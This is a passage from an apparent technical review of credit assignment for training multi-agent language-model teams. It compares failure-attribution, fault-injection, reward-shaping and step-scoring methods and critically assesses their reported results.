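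To measure how often each method gave credit the wrong sign, the researchers estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions from 128 continuations each. Among decisions that mattered, the sign was wrong in 31.8% of cases with GRPO's shared score, 21.7% with independent replays and 6.9% with TWICE. Training a small model with TWICE's credits raised its average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks to 42.7%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO and 41.2% for independent replays under the same budget rule. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore came from testing alternatives, and shared randomness added the last 1.5 points.

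The method keeps compute manageable by testing only some decisions, mainly those where the twins are likely to disagree. It usually tests each one with a single twin. Training generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO. GRPO with twice as many runs reached only 38.1%.

These agents worked alone and made at most eight searches. Teams may benefit less, because one changed message alters what every later agent reads, so the shared random numbers no longer produce the same words. Even with single agents, the correlation between twins fell from 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect to 0.21 for the most important ones. Live web services and other tools that can't repeat their answers also weaken the correlation, although the credit stays correct on average.

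### Verified blame as training data

A developer can also store the verdicts verified by replay as labels and train a small model to predict them from the log. The model can then be used to attribute new failures without rerunning anything. *AgenTracer*, the most complete example, uses runs of six multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

After a failed run, an analyser model (DeepSeek-R1) reads the log, the error messages and the correct answer. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction that should not give away the solution. The pipeline replays the run with that correction. If the run still fails, the analyser moves on to the next step. The first step whose correction makes the run succeed becomes the label.

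The pipeline also injects faults into successful runs, much as Who&When Pro does. If a run then fails, the corrupted step becomes the label. Together the two routes produced 2,476 labelled failures: 1,288 from programming, 630 from mathematics and 558 from general tasks.

Replaying each step only once limits the work for a 40-step failure to the equivalent of about 20 full runs, but lucky recoveries can produce wrong labels. Canale and Soulis report that unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures in another dataset. If each replay has that chance of succeeding by luck, and ten harmless steps come before the real cause, the search stops too early with probability $1 - 0.931^{10} \approx 51\%$. It can also stop too early because the analyser knows the answer, and any hint that slips into an early correction makes that step look decisive.

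The attributor itself is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which *AgenTracer* trains with GRPO on these labels. For a guess that names agent $\hat\imath$ and step $\hat t$, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}\Big[0.5\, e^{-(\hat t - t^*)^2/2} + 0.5\,\mathbb{I}(\hat\imath = i^*)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required form and 0 otherwise. A perfect answer earns 1. Naming the right agent but missing the step by one earns 0.80, and missing it by ten earns 0.50. The partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can hit the exact step.

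Without access to the correct answers, the trained model named the right agent in 63.7% of the short Who&When runs and the right step in 37.3%. On the long runs it scored 63.8% and 20.7%. Before training, the same model had found the right step in 5.6% of the short runs and 3.5% of the long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, found it in 38.8% and 19.0%. The trained model's lead on the 58 long runs amounts to a single run, so it matched the larger model, at a fraction of the cost, rather than beating it. The commercial models of 2026 are well ahead of both. On held-out runs from its own pipeline, the trained model found the step in 57.6% of the mathematics failures but only 18.9% of the programming ones.

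*AgenTracer* then tested whether the verdicts help a team without changing its weights. After a failed attempt, it added the attributor's written reasoning to the prompts for the next attempt, for three rounds. Three existing systems gained between 4.8 and 14.2 points on benchmarks of general tasks, programming and mathematics. Feedback from CRITIC, an older method running on the larger GPT-4.1, made one of the same systems about 5 points worse on the general tasks. *AgenTracer* compared its feedback with other kinds of feedback but not with a plain retry, so part of the gain may come from runs that would have recovered without any feedback. The team also received a paragraph of criticism, which contains far more information than the name of an agent and a step.

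### Do injected faults resemble natural ones?

Injecting errors avoids the long search for a cause, and it is the only method Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use in *Aegis*. They started from successful runs of six systems and had a language model introduce errors by altering chosen agents' instructions or replacing their output. The errors follow 14 types that earlier researchers had found in about 150 real failures, such as ignoring a role, withholding information or skipping a check. They kept only the runs that then failed, which gave 9,533 examples.

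The labels in *Aegis* name the faulty agents and the types of error, but not the step. They may also blame agents whose errors weren't needed for the failure, because a run contains 2.6 injected errors on average and Kong and colleagues check only that the run fails. In MacNet, a system with four agents, they targeted 3.6 agents on average, so the labels blame nearly every agent. Both *Aegis* and *AgenTracer* also regenerate the whole run after an injection. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that *Who&When Pro* criticizes this because the part before the fault can then change too.

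As evidence that the injected failures in *Aegis* are realistic, Kong and colleagues compared whole logs. They turned each log into a vector that represents its meaning, and the vectors for injected failures mixed with those from two collections of natural failures. *Aegis* was 0.52 from one natural collection and 0.40 from the other, while the two natural collections were 0.49 apart. But a vector for a whole log mostly reflects what the agents talked about, so it can't show whether the one spoiled message looks like a mistake the agent would have made itself.

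Training results are a harder test, and they suggest that injected failures differ from natural ones. Training a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate the *Aegis* labels raised its score for naming faulty agents from 35.8 to 76.5 out of 100 on injected failures, but only from 49.9 to 51.1 on the natural failures in Who&When. Reinforcement learning on the same data scored higher on natural failures (54.4) but lower on injected ones (49.7). When Kong and colleagues continued the imitation training past two passes through the data, scores kept rising on injected failures but fell on natural ones. They conclude that the model had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data.

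*DataTrace* (2026) compares natural and injected faults in data pipelines. Three models ranked in the same order on both, but the best found the cause of 70% of the natural faults and 43% of the injected ones, the reverse of the pattern on Who&When. The two sets had no fault types in common. Natural faults were almost all logic errors that raised no alarm, while many injected ones broke the structure of the data. The percentages are rough because there were only ten natural incidents, but the mismatch in types is unlikely to be due to chance.

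Injection also starts from tasks the team can already do, but a team in training fails mostly on tasks it can't. An attributor meant for training therefore needs labels from the team's own failures, checked by repeated replay with placebos. It would need new labels from time to time, because training changes which mistakes the team makes.

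## Is the blamed step the one that training should punish?

Replaying a failed run repeatedly can show that changing one step would have rescued it, but not whether training should make the action at that step less likely. A planner may choose the plan with the best odds and still fail. Another plan would have succeeded that time, but training the planner to avoid the better plan would make it fail more often.

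Training needs the advantage, which is the difference between two averages:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average final score when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the team then continues under its current policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might take in $s$, weighted by their probabilities. Both averages cover everything that could happen next, including good and bad luck, whereas a decisive error is defined for one run that has already ended.

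The decisive-error test also compares the action with a correct one, which this agent might never produce, rather than with what the agent would usually do.

### When blame and advantage agree

Suppose a planner chooses between a bold plan, which succeeds 60% of the time, and a cautious plan, which succeeds 50% of the time. If it picks each plan half the time, $V$ is 0.55. The bold plan then has an advantage of +0.05 and the cautious plan −0.05, so training should favour the bold plan.

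Suppose a perfect judge blames the planner whenever the chosen plan fails and the other plan would have succeeded. If the outcomes of the two plans are independent, the judge blames the planner in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs with the bold plan and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of runs with the cautious plan. This 10-point gap equals the gap in the plans' success rates.

The two gaps are always equal, with or without independence. The judge blames plan $a$ exactly when at least one plan would have succeeded and $a$ would not, so

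$$P(\text{blame} \mid a) = P(\text{at least one plan would succeed}) - P(a \text{ succeeds}).$$

The first term is the same for every plan and cancels when we compare two of them.

| How the outcomes are related | At least one plan would succeed | Blame for bold | Blame for cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold works whenever cautious does | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Both work together as rarely as possible | 100% | 40% | 50% |

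The proof holds for any number of plans, provided that the planner cannot foresee its luck and the judge considers the same set of plans whichever one the planner chose. A penalty of −1 per accusation then trains the planner, on average, in the same direction as the success rate. With independent outcomes, the plans score −0.20 and −0.30, and subtracting their mean of −0.25 gives +0.05 and −0.05 again.

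Many individual verdicts still blame the plan that training should favour. In 100 runs of the bold plan, the judge accurately blames that plan 20 times, and only the larger number of verdicts against the cautious plan outweighs these. Zhang and colleagues require a decisive error to be a mistake, which would rule out blaming the choice of the better plan. However, to apply this rule, the judge must already know which plan is better, and that is what training is supposed to find out.

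### Verdicts that teach the wrong lesson

A real judge usually has access only to the plan that the team tried. Suppose it treats bold plans as reckless, so it blames the planner when a bold plan fails and the solver when a cautious one fails. The planner is then penalized in 40% of bold runs and 0% of cautious runs. Training on these penalties alone teaches it to choose the cautious plan, which is worse. Adding them to the shared reward with weight $w$ gives the bold plan an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4$w$ and the cautious plan 0.5, so the planner still switches to the cautious plan once $w$ exceeds 0.25.

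If the outcomes are independent, this judge is right about the planner in half of the failed bold runs and 40% of the failed cautious ones. Its errors do harm because they always excuse the cautious plan, so more runs would not average them out as they would random errors.

Joint errors cause a different problem. Suppose the data engineer saves the test features with their rows shuffled, and in the same run the analyst writes predictions in a format that the contest rejects. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the other one, so the run still fails. A test that changes one step at a time finds no decisive error, although each agent made a fatal one. (This is the reverse of Shah's artificial case, where correcting either step was enough.)

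If each agent independently makes its mistake in 30% of runs, both do so in 9% of runs, or 18% of failures. Testing one step at a time is still fair on average. It blames the engineer's mistake in the 70% of cases where the analyst makes no mistake, which matches the 70 points by which the engineer's mistake lowers the success rate. An attributor that must always pick one step is less fair. If it picks the earliest, it blames the engineer's mistake every time and the analyst's only 70% of the time, although the two mistakes lower the success rate equally.

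That bias can help early in training. If both agents erred 95% of the time, correcting one would rarely rescue a run, so they would learn little from the true advantage. Blaming the earliest mistake would at least teach the engineer quickly, and the analyst would start receiving blame once the engineer had improved.

Qi and colleagues note that attribution, which usually names one agent and one step, can be extended to several agents and steps when causes interact. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) defines attribution as finding the set of wrong steps that no later step corrects and that contribute to the failure. Identifying a set avoids an arbitrary choice of one step, but it doesn't show how much each mistake contributed. For a single agent, *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) first finds where a run became irrecoverable, then compares alternative continuations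 from the same points to work out how much each decision mattered.

The decisive-error definition also sets no limit on how good the "correct" replacement may be. A planner's first message could contain the complete solution, and almost any failed run would then have succeeded. If every action that could have been better counts as a mistake, the first step is blamed for every failure. The planner would be penalized in 40% of bold runs and 50% of cautious ones, which gives it the same information as the shared reward, and the other agents would learn nothing. Shah's resampling avoids this by drawing the replacement from the agent's own policy. This matches the advantage, which compares an action with what the policy would do on average.

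### Judging an action by its failed runs

An attributor that reads only failures never sees the same action succeed. Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, analyse a related problem in single agents that answer questions about images with the help of search tools. They split the value of a tool call by the outcome of the run:

$$Q = p^+\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{success}] + (1-p^+)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{failure}],$$

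where $p^+$ is the probability of success after the call and $\hat A$ is the advantage that GRPO assigns to the whole run. In a failed run, GRPO gives the call a negative score as if the first term did not exist. Dong and colleagues call this credit misassignment.

In the planner example, the mean score is 0.55, so a successful run gets +0.45 and a failed run gets −0.55. When the bold plan fails, it gets −0.55 even though its true advantage is +0.05, an error of 0.60. (Dong and colleagues' printed formula for this bias has the right sign but omits a term, and would give 0.27.) As with the data engineer's careful cleaning, the error disappears once successful runs are included, because 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.05.

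The average blame penalty should include successful runs, scored as zero. Suppose a developer instead subtracts the mean penalty among failures from each failed run's score, a common way to reduce noise. The perfect judge blames the planner in 50 of every 90 failures, so this adds 0.56 to each of those scores. The cautious plan gets this bonus more often because it fails more, which shrinks the gap between the plans from 0.10 to 0.044. If the judge blamed the planner for every failure, the gap would disappear.

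Dong and colleagues found that, at a moderate similarity threshold, more than half of the tool calls in failed runs matched a call in a successful run on the same question. A match does not prove that the call was useful. For example, all image searches for one question use the same image, so they match whether or not they help.

TAPO reduces the penalty on matched calls:

$$A_k \leftarrow \min(\hat A + \beta F,\, 0).$$

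$F$ is the product of the match's similarity, the share of successful runs that contain a match, and the average advantage of the matching calls. With two successes in a group of eight, GRPO's normalised scores are +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If both successful runs made the same call as a failed run, the call's penalty in the failed run shrinks from −0.58 to −0.14 at $\beta = 0.25$, and to zero at $\beta = 0.8$.

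With a 4-billion-parameter model, TAPO raised average accuracy on seven search benchmarks from 56.3% under GRPO to 59.6% at $\beta = 0.25$ and 61.2% at $\beta = 0.8$. Ignoring how many successful runs contained the match lowered accuracy to 55.0% at $\beta = 1$, below plain GRPO.

These gains may come mainly from TAPO counteracting a decline in tool use. Under plain GRPO, the agent made fewer and fewer tool calls as training went on. Removing a bias probably doesn't explain the gains, since GRPO's updates already pointed in the right direction on average. TAPO introduces a bias of its own by reducing penalties in failed runs while leaving full credit in successful ones.

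### Step scores that leave the best policy unchanged

A developer who adds step scores to the final reward risks changing which policy is best, as the judge that dislikes bold plans did. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added score that avoids this, called potential-based shaping:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ is any function that rates situations, $s'$ is the situation after the action, and $\gamma$ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. Added up from step $t$ to the end of the run, the intermediate terms cancel:

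$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}F(s_k,s_{k+1}) = \gamma^{T-t}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_t).$$

If the potential at the end is zero, only $-\Phi(s_t)$ remains. The agent's action at step $t$ cannot change that number, so every action available there gains or loses the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any added reward not of this form can make a worse policy optimal in some task.

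A natural potential is the estimated probability that the team will succeed. Suppose this probability is 0.6 before the data engineer saves its files and 0.1 after it saves them without the labels. Without discounting, the omission scores −0.5. If the modeller rebuilds the labels and the probability returns to 0.6, the repair scores +0.5.

The rewards for breaking the files and then repairing them sum to zero, so a team gains nothing by repeating the cycle. A fixed bonus for each repair would reward this repetition. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for steps can favour longer runs, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which runs the policy prefers.

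If the estimated probabilities are exact, the average step score for an action is its advantage. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, provided that final situations have a potential of zero. That would let a developer update the attributor as the team's mistakes change. But *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only which policies are best, and a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

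The training algorithm must also add up the later step scores. If it uses each step's score alone as the advantage, the potential terms don't cancel, and errors in the potential directly affect the update. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation, which GRPO applies within every group, among the features of modern training that affect whether the guarantee holds.

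*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that can write code to crop or enlarge an image. It elicits one answer just before the tool call and another after it, rates each +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and scores the call as the second rating minus the first. A run that turns a wrong answer into a right one scores +2, while a run whose answer was right all along scores 0. This score resembles potential-based shaping, but shaping would also credit the reasoning that reached the right answer before the call, so both runs would receive the same total. Without that credit, runs in which the model needed the tool get a higher extra score.

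Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping doesn't change a team's Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The equilibria stay the same because shaping doesn't alter any agent's best response to the others.

It can still change which equilibrium a team reaches, because it affects what the agents try during training. One data-science team might learn to save the labels at step 3, while another learns to omit them and have the modeller rebuild them every time. Both arrangements could be stable, even if the second wastes work.

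### Do low step scores match the annotated errors?

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, tested directly whether an estimate of the advantage picks out the steps that experts blame. Their score, progress advantage, needs no labels and no replay. It compares the probability that a model gives an action after reinforcement learning with the probability under the reference model that training started from:

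$$\tilde A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\tilde\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

In this kind of training, the model maximises reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The best policy changes an action's probability from its value under the reference model by an amount that depends on the action's advantage, so the advantage can be calculated from the two probabilities. The result includes the effect of the penalty and is exact for a fully optimised model, even when tools return unpredictable results.

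Oh and colleagues combined the token scores within each step and blamed the step with the lowest result. They compared the blamed steps with the expert labels in Who&When. On the long runs, the method roughly matched *AgenTracer*, which finds the faulty step in about a fifth of them. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, so a developer who had to fix that choice in advance might get worse results.

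The score seems better at comparing whole runs. Oh and colleagues used it to choose one of eight attempts at each task in four agent benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen attempts had an average success rate of 62.1%, compared with 54.7% for an average attempt. With the smaller Gemma 4 4B, the rates were 38.8% and 33.1%.

In a controlled test on two puzzle games, they knew the true reference because they had trained the model themselves. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable results, the score picked a successful run out of 128 for every starting position. In FrozenLake, where the intended move works only 80% of the time, the runs it picked remained far below the best possible choice.

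The low match with expert labels doesn't show that the score would train a team badly. A plan with a positive advantage can be the decisive error in a particular run, and a more accurate estimate of its advantage would then disagree with the label. The Who&When runs also came from teams built on GPT-4o, while the scores came from other models and so measure progress under those models' policies rather than the team's. Oh and colleagues did not use the scores to train a team.

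### Updating only the agent held responsible

Training can also use blame to choose which agents learn from a run, a practice that *MRC-MMAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues against. The method trains one model to play three roles through different prompts. A solver searches for evidence and proposes an answer to a question about an image. An inspector, who can't see the correct answer, accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection, a second solver continues from the existing evidence. The reward combines the final answer (weight 0.7), valid formatting (0.1) and the quality of the inspection and correction (0.2).

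Their method gives every role the same advantage for the run. The alternative they consider is a mask, $z_t$, which is 1 for tokens from the role held responsible and 0 for all others. Leaving aside the different numbers of tokens, the mask changes the gradient by

$$g_{\text{mask}} - g_{\text{full}} \approx -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_t (1-z_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The difference is zero only if the removed terms cancel on average. Subtracting a baseline, a number that does not depend on the agent's action, never changes the expected gradient. CCPO relies on this when it removes an agent to measure its contribution. A mask may change the expected gradient because it depends on the answers and decisions that the model has just produced.

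Wang and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. A solver may find the right answer but support it so poorly that the inspector rejects it. If the mask then updates only the inspector, the solver doesn't learn to give better evidence. A mask can also concentrate credit on a mistake. Suppose the inspector wrongly rejects a correct answer, the second solver finds it again, and the run ends with a reward of 0.8 while most others in the group score 0.1. The advantage is positive, and the mask applies all of it to the wrong rejection.

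The derivation shows that masking can bias training, but masking does not always do so. In the planner example, if the perfect judge removes the planner's update from failures in which neither plan would have worked, it removes 20% of runs under either plan and so favours neither. The bold plan's average update is then 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.16 and the cautious plan's is 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.06, which preserves the correct gap of 0.10. With the judge that excuses cautious plans, the averages are 0.05 for the bold plan and 0.225 for the cautious plan, so the planner learns the cautious plan, which is worse.

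Wang and colleagues tested a mask they call ideal because it uses the true correctness of each role's output. The mask trains only the solver when the solver is wrong and the inspector notices, and only the inspector when it rejects a correct answer. Training rewards fell substantially below those of the full update, and the model made fewer tool calls. Wrong labels can't explain the drop, but the labels record only whether each output was correct, not whether a different action would have changed the result. Wang and colleagues show the comparison only as training curves, with no benchmark accuracy for the masked version.

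TACO uses a mask closer to the perfect judge's. It gives a tool call no credit or blame for the final answer if the answer was just as right or wrong before the call. Feng and colleagues report that the trained model averaged 68.1% on twelve image benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best other tool-using model of similar size. The models also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

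The argument about bias also applies to a team of separate models. Each model's gradient contains only its own tokens, and masking leaves that gradient unbiased only if the removed terms cancel for that model. The size of the loss in Wang and colleagues' experiment may not carry over, because their roles share all their weights. When they trained only the inspector's passages, the accuracy of the solver's first attempt rose from 18.4% to 41.1%, although that attempt comes before any inspection. Part of the rise may reflect better formatting, but an update to one role clearly changed another. With separate models, training the inspector would leave a masked solver unchanged, so the solver would avoid harmful side effects but also miss any benefits.

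## Does scoring every action of every agent improve the team?

Attributing a failure to one step leaves the other steps without a score. In MAPPA, a method from Li and colleagues, a coach instead scores every action of every agent, in both successful and failed runs. The three agents start as copies of one small model, but each has its own weights, so training one can't damage another's abilities.

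The coach, a version of Gemini, rates each action from 0 to 10 based on the agent's role, input and tool results, and the program rescales the score to between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues found that scores out of ten worked better than decimals, probably because language models' training data contains so many ratings in that form. The coach's input includes the correct answer, or the measured quality of the predictions, only when it scores the last action of the last agent.

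On the data-science tasks, the coach also gets a list of the files that earlier agents saved. Its rules for missing files trace a failure back by only one agent: the data engineer is at fault for missing test features, and the modeller for a missing model. In the run with the missing labels, the model is missing too, so a coach that followed the rules literally would blame the modeller. A capable coach may look further back, since the same instructions ask for the root cause.

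Blaming an earlier agent also doesn't lower that agent's score, because the coach scores each action separately. The data engineer loses points only if the coach notices the missing file when scoring the data engineer's own action. A summary of the project on the forum LessWrong, *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai*, reports that this kind of blame seems to work without counterfactual re-runs. Li and colleagues give examples of good verdicts but don't report how often the coach blames the right agent.

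### From scores to updates

The update uses three quantities for each action:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{coach}} - \beta D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k, \qquad \hat A_t = \frac{A_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The first is the coach's score minus a small penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) for moving away from the starting model. The second adds up the scores from this action onwards. The third subtracts the mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, both computed over all agents' actions in the batch.

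Li and colleagues did not keep GRPO, which requires all samples in a group to share the same input. They could have met that requirement by freezing the earlier agents' output and sampling each agent separately, but this takes extra runs for every agent and stops the agents from adapting to one another. They also expect averaging across the whole batch to reduce the noise in the coach's scores.

Summing can give different training signals to actions that the coach scored equally. Suppose an agent takes three actions and the coach gives each of them 0.5. Leaving out the small penalty, the sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. After subtracting their mean of 1.0, the first action gets +0.5, the second 0 and the third −0.5. The paper's main text could be read as summing across agents, but its appendix specifies that each sum includes only one agent's own actions. The analyst's scores therefore never count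 toward the data engineer's sums, and the coach alone has to divide credit between agents.

This head start for early actions is mostly noise. Any first action gets the same bonus, so on average the bonus doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The number of turns is a bigger problem. Because the coach's scores are never negative, every extra turn adds to the sum. If each action scores 0.5, an agent that finishes in one action collects 0.5, while one that spreads the same work over three collects 1.5. In the data-science team, MAPPA caps turns at three for the data engineer, five for the modeller and two for the analyst, which limits this incentive but doesn't remove it.

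Normalising over all agents together carries a risk of its own, which Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, analysed for teams trained on a shared final score. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ be the mean and variance of the score over agent $k$'s own actions. The squared size of that agent's gradient then grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Even with a shared score, the averages differ between agents, because some act mostly in successful runs and others mostly in failed ones. Suppose a team succeeds in 10% of its runs, but half of one agent's actions occur in successful runs. The factor is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09 ≈ 4.6, so this agent's updates are about twice as large as they should be.

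When Feng and colleagues normalised each agent separately, using its own mean and spread, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.5 points in four mathematics settings and by 1.1 to 2.4 points in three of four search settings. In the fourth search setting, a team of separate 7-billion-parameter models trained with plain GRPO stopped calling its search agent and scored 28.0%, compared with 43.8% under per-agent normalisation. MAPPA's agents are also separate models, and their sums may differ just because some agents take more turns. Li and colleagues did not try normalising per agent.

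### What MAPPA's training runs achieved

The mathematics team has a problem solver that drafts a solution, a code executor that can check it in Python, and a verifier that gives the final answer. Li and colleagues trained it on 512 problems from past years of AIME, an American school competition, and tested it on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME and 32 from AMC, a slightly easier competition. They tried two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. They trained the data-science team, also built on Qwen3-4B, on 64 contests and tested it on six others.

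| Test | Model size | Before training (%) | Best checkpoint (%) | Gain (points) | Gain that picking the best checkpoint could produce by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1.5B | 24.2 | 29.2 | 5.0 | up to about 8 |
| AIME | 4B | 49.2 | 66.7 | 17.5 | up to about 9 |
| AMC | 1.5B | 60.9 | 78.1 | 17.2 | up to about 9 |
| AMC | 4B | 78.1 | 85.9 | 7.8 | up to about 7 |
| Data science | 4B | 50.0 | 66.7 | 16.7 | up to about 22 |

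The last column gives a rough estimate of how far a team's best score would exceed its true level by chance if the team learned nothing. Each result comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each test. They tested the mathematics teams about 26 times during training and the data-science team about 42 times. With that many noisy tests, the margin is about two standard errors. The calculation treats all attempts as independent, which probably overstates the noise.

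By this standard, the two large gains in mathematics are real improvements, but luck could explain the 5.0-point gain and most of the 7.8-point gain. In a further run, where each agent saw only the previous agent's output, scores rose by 3.9 points on AMC and 5.8 on AIME, which luck could also explain.

It is less clear what the mathematics teams learned. The program cut off each agent's output, including its private reasoning, at 4,000 tokens. During training, all three agents of the 4B team wrote shorter answers, and the code executor used Python much more often. Some of the 17.5-point gain may therefore come from finishing within the limit, which a reward for the final answer alone could also have taught.

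The data-science result is weaker than it looks. The test had 24 attempts at the six contests, so the rise from 50.0% to 66.7% was from 12 successes to 16. By the end of training, successes had fallen to 14 and the team had drifted towards regression tasks, where the coach scored it more generously.

Li and colleagues also report that quality improved by up to 47%. This is the fall in average error on regression tasks, from 23.2% to 12.3%, with each failed attempt counted as a 50% error. Among successful attempts, average error fell only from 7.1% to 6.9%. So nearly all of the improvement comes from two more attempts producing a submission, which is already reflected in the success rate.

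The study never trained the same team on the final score alone. It compared trained teams only with the untrained team, so the results show that the teams improved but not that scoring each action helped. The coach also has the correct answer at the last step, which puts some outcome reward into the step scores and makes the effect of scoring each action harder to isolate.

### Teams trained with and without step scores

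Two other projects include the missing comparison, though neither uses a judge like MAPPA's. *MATPO-PR* (2026) trains one 14-billion-parameter model to act as both the planner and the workers it sends to search the web. After each worker reports back, the planner tries to answer the question from the information gathered so far, and the step reward depends on whether that answer is correct. These attempts don't affect the rest of the run.

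| Benchmark | Final reward only (%) | With step rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text questions | 36.89 | 40.90 |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.29 | 33.09 |
| FRAMES | 62.14 | 64.20 |

The results all improved, by 2.1 to 4.0 points, but these gains are small enough that a second training run could change them noticeably. *MATPO-PR* also warns that changes in the search service shifted its results over time. The step reward requires a known answer to every question. It scores how well the planner can answer after a worker's search, so a worker that found nothing new still gets the full score if the planner could already answer.

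In the second project, *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained a supervisor that decides which of six specialist agents should read which article, then judges how strong the evidence is that a gene causes a disease. They did not train the specialists. One version of the supervisor was rewarded only on its final judgement, while the other was also rewarded for calling the same specialists on the same articles as the experts' records imply.

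The step reward raised accuracy from 73.2% to 75.0%, or about four of the 220 test cases, which could easily be due to chance. Agreement with the experts' route rose from 0.392 to 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1. The supervisor trained on outcomes had learned to reach nearly as many correct judgements by consulting the wrong specialists or articles. That is a good reason to reward steps where doctors must be able to follow the evidence, even if accuracy barely changes. But Lee and colleagues had expert labels for every step, and during training they replaced the specialists' replies with the correct ones, so the supervisor never had to learn from the specialists' mistakes.

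### Step scores that guide a search

Step scores can also help a team without changing its agents' weights. In *MASPRM*, Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) train a model to estimate how likely a team is to end with the right answer, given the messages so far. They use it to steer the team while it works, and explicitly not to train the agents.

The training data come from a tree search. At each turn, the acting agent proposes several messages, and the search follows many of these branches to a final answer, scored +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. A message's value is the average score of all branches that pass through it, so no person has to label any step. The model then learns to rank messages proposed at the same point. For a new question, another tree search uses the model's estimates to select which branches to extend.

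Yazdani and colleagues compared this model with one of equal size that scores only finished answers. Both used the same kind of search and a similar amount of computation. The teams had three or four agents, each an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Finished answers, 1.5B scorer (%) | Every step, 1.5B scorer (%) | Finished answers, 7B scorer (%) | Every step, 7B scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
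| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.8 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 82.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 45.3 | 47.3 | 46.2 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2 | 68.8 | 67.1 | 75.2 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 40.2 | 42.2 | 41.4 | 45.5 |

Scoring every step gained 2.0 to 3.0 points with the small scorer and 4.1 to 14.5 with the large one. The advantage mostly disappeared when the team produced five complete answers and the scorer only helped choose among them. In that setup, the small step scorer did no better than the small answer scorer, and the large one was ahead by 1.2 to 4.1 points. Step scores therefore help most when they can change what the team does next.

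The scorer also works better when it sees the whole conversation. When it saw only the messages available to the acting agent, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.9% to 77.4%. This supports giving the coach information that the agents lack, as MAPPA does, though MAPPA's coach still sees one action at a time.

The estimates are close to what is needed for training, because the change in estimated value from one message to the next is the potential-based score that leaves the best policy unchanged. However, training on a bad estimate builds the error into the agent, whereas a search can recover by trying another branch. The search uses about 34 agent calls for each GSM8K question instead of four. Training would require its extra computation only once, and the trained team would then need only four calls per question.

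### A controlled comparison with one agent

The clearest evidence that a judge's step scores improve training comes from single agents. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, added step scores to GRPO and left everything else as it was. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev, the model behind the BLADE attributor, without any further training. After each run, Jev reads the log and answers one yes-or-no question per step, namely whether the step made progress towards completing the task. It returns a probability $p_{i,k}$ for step $k$ of run $i$, and the step's advantage becomes

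$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + w\,c_{i,k}, \qquad c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k}-\mu_x}{\max(\sigma_x,\,0.1)}.$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities over all steps of the eight runs of task $x$, and $w$ is a weight. The floor of 0.1 prevents tiny differences from turning into large credits.

The agent, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, learned tasks in two environments. In ALFWorld, it does household chores in a text simulation, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a description.

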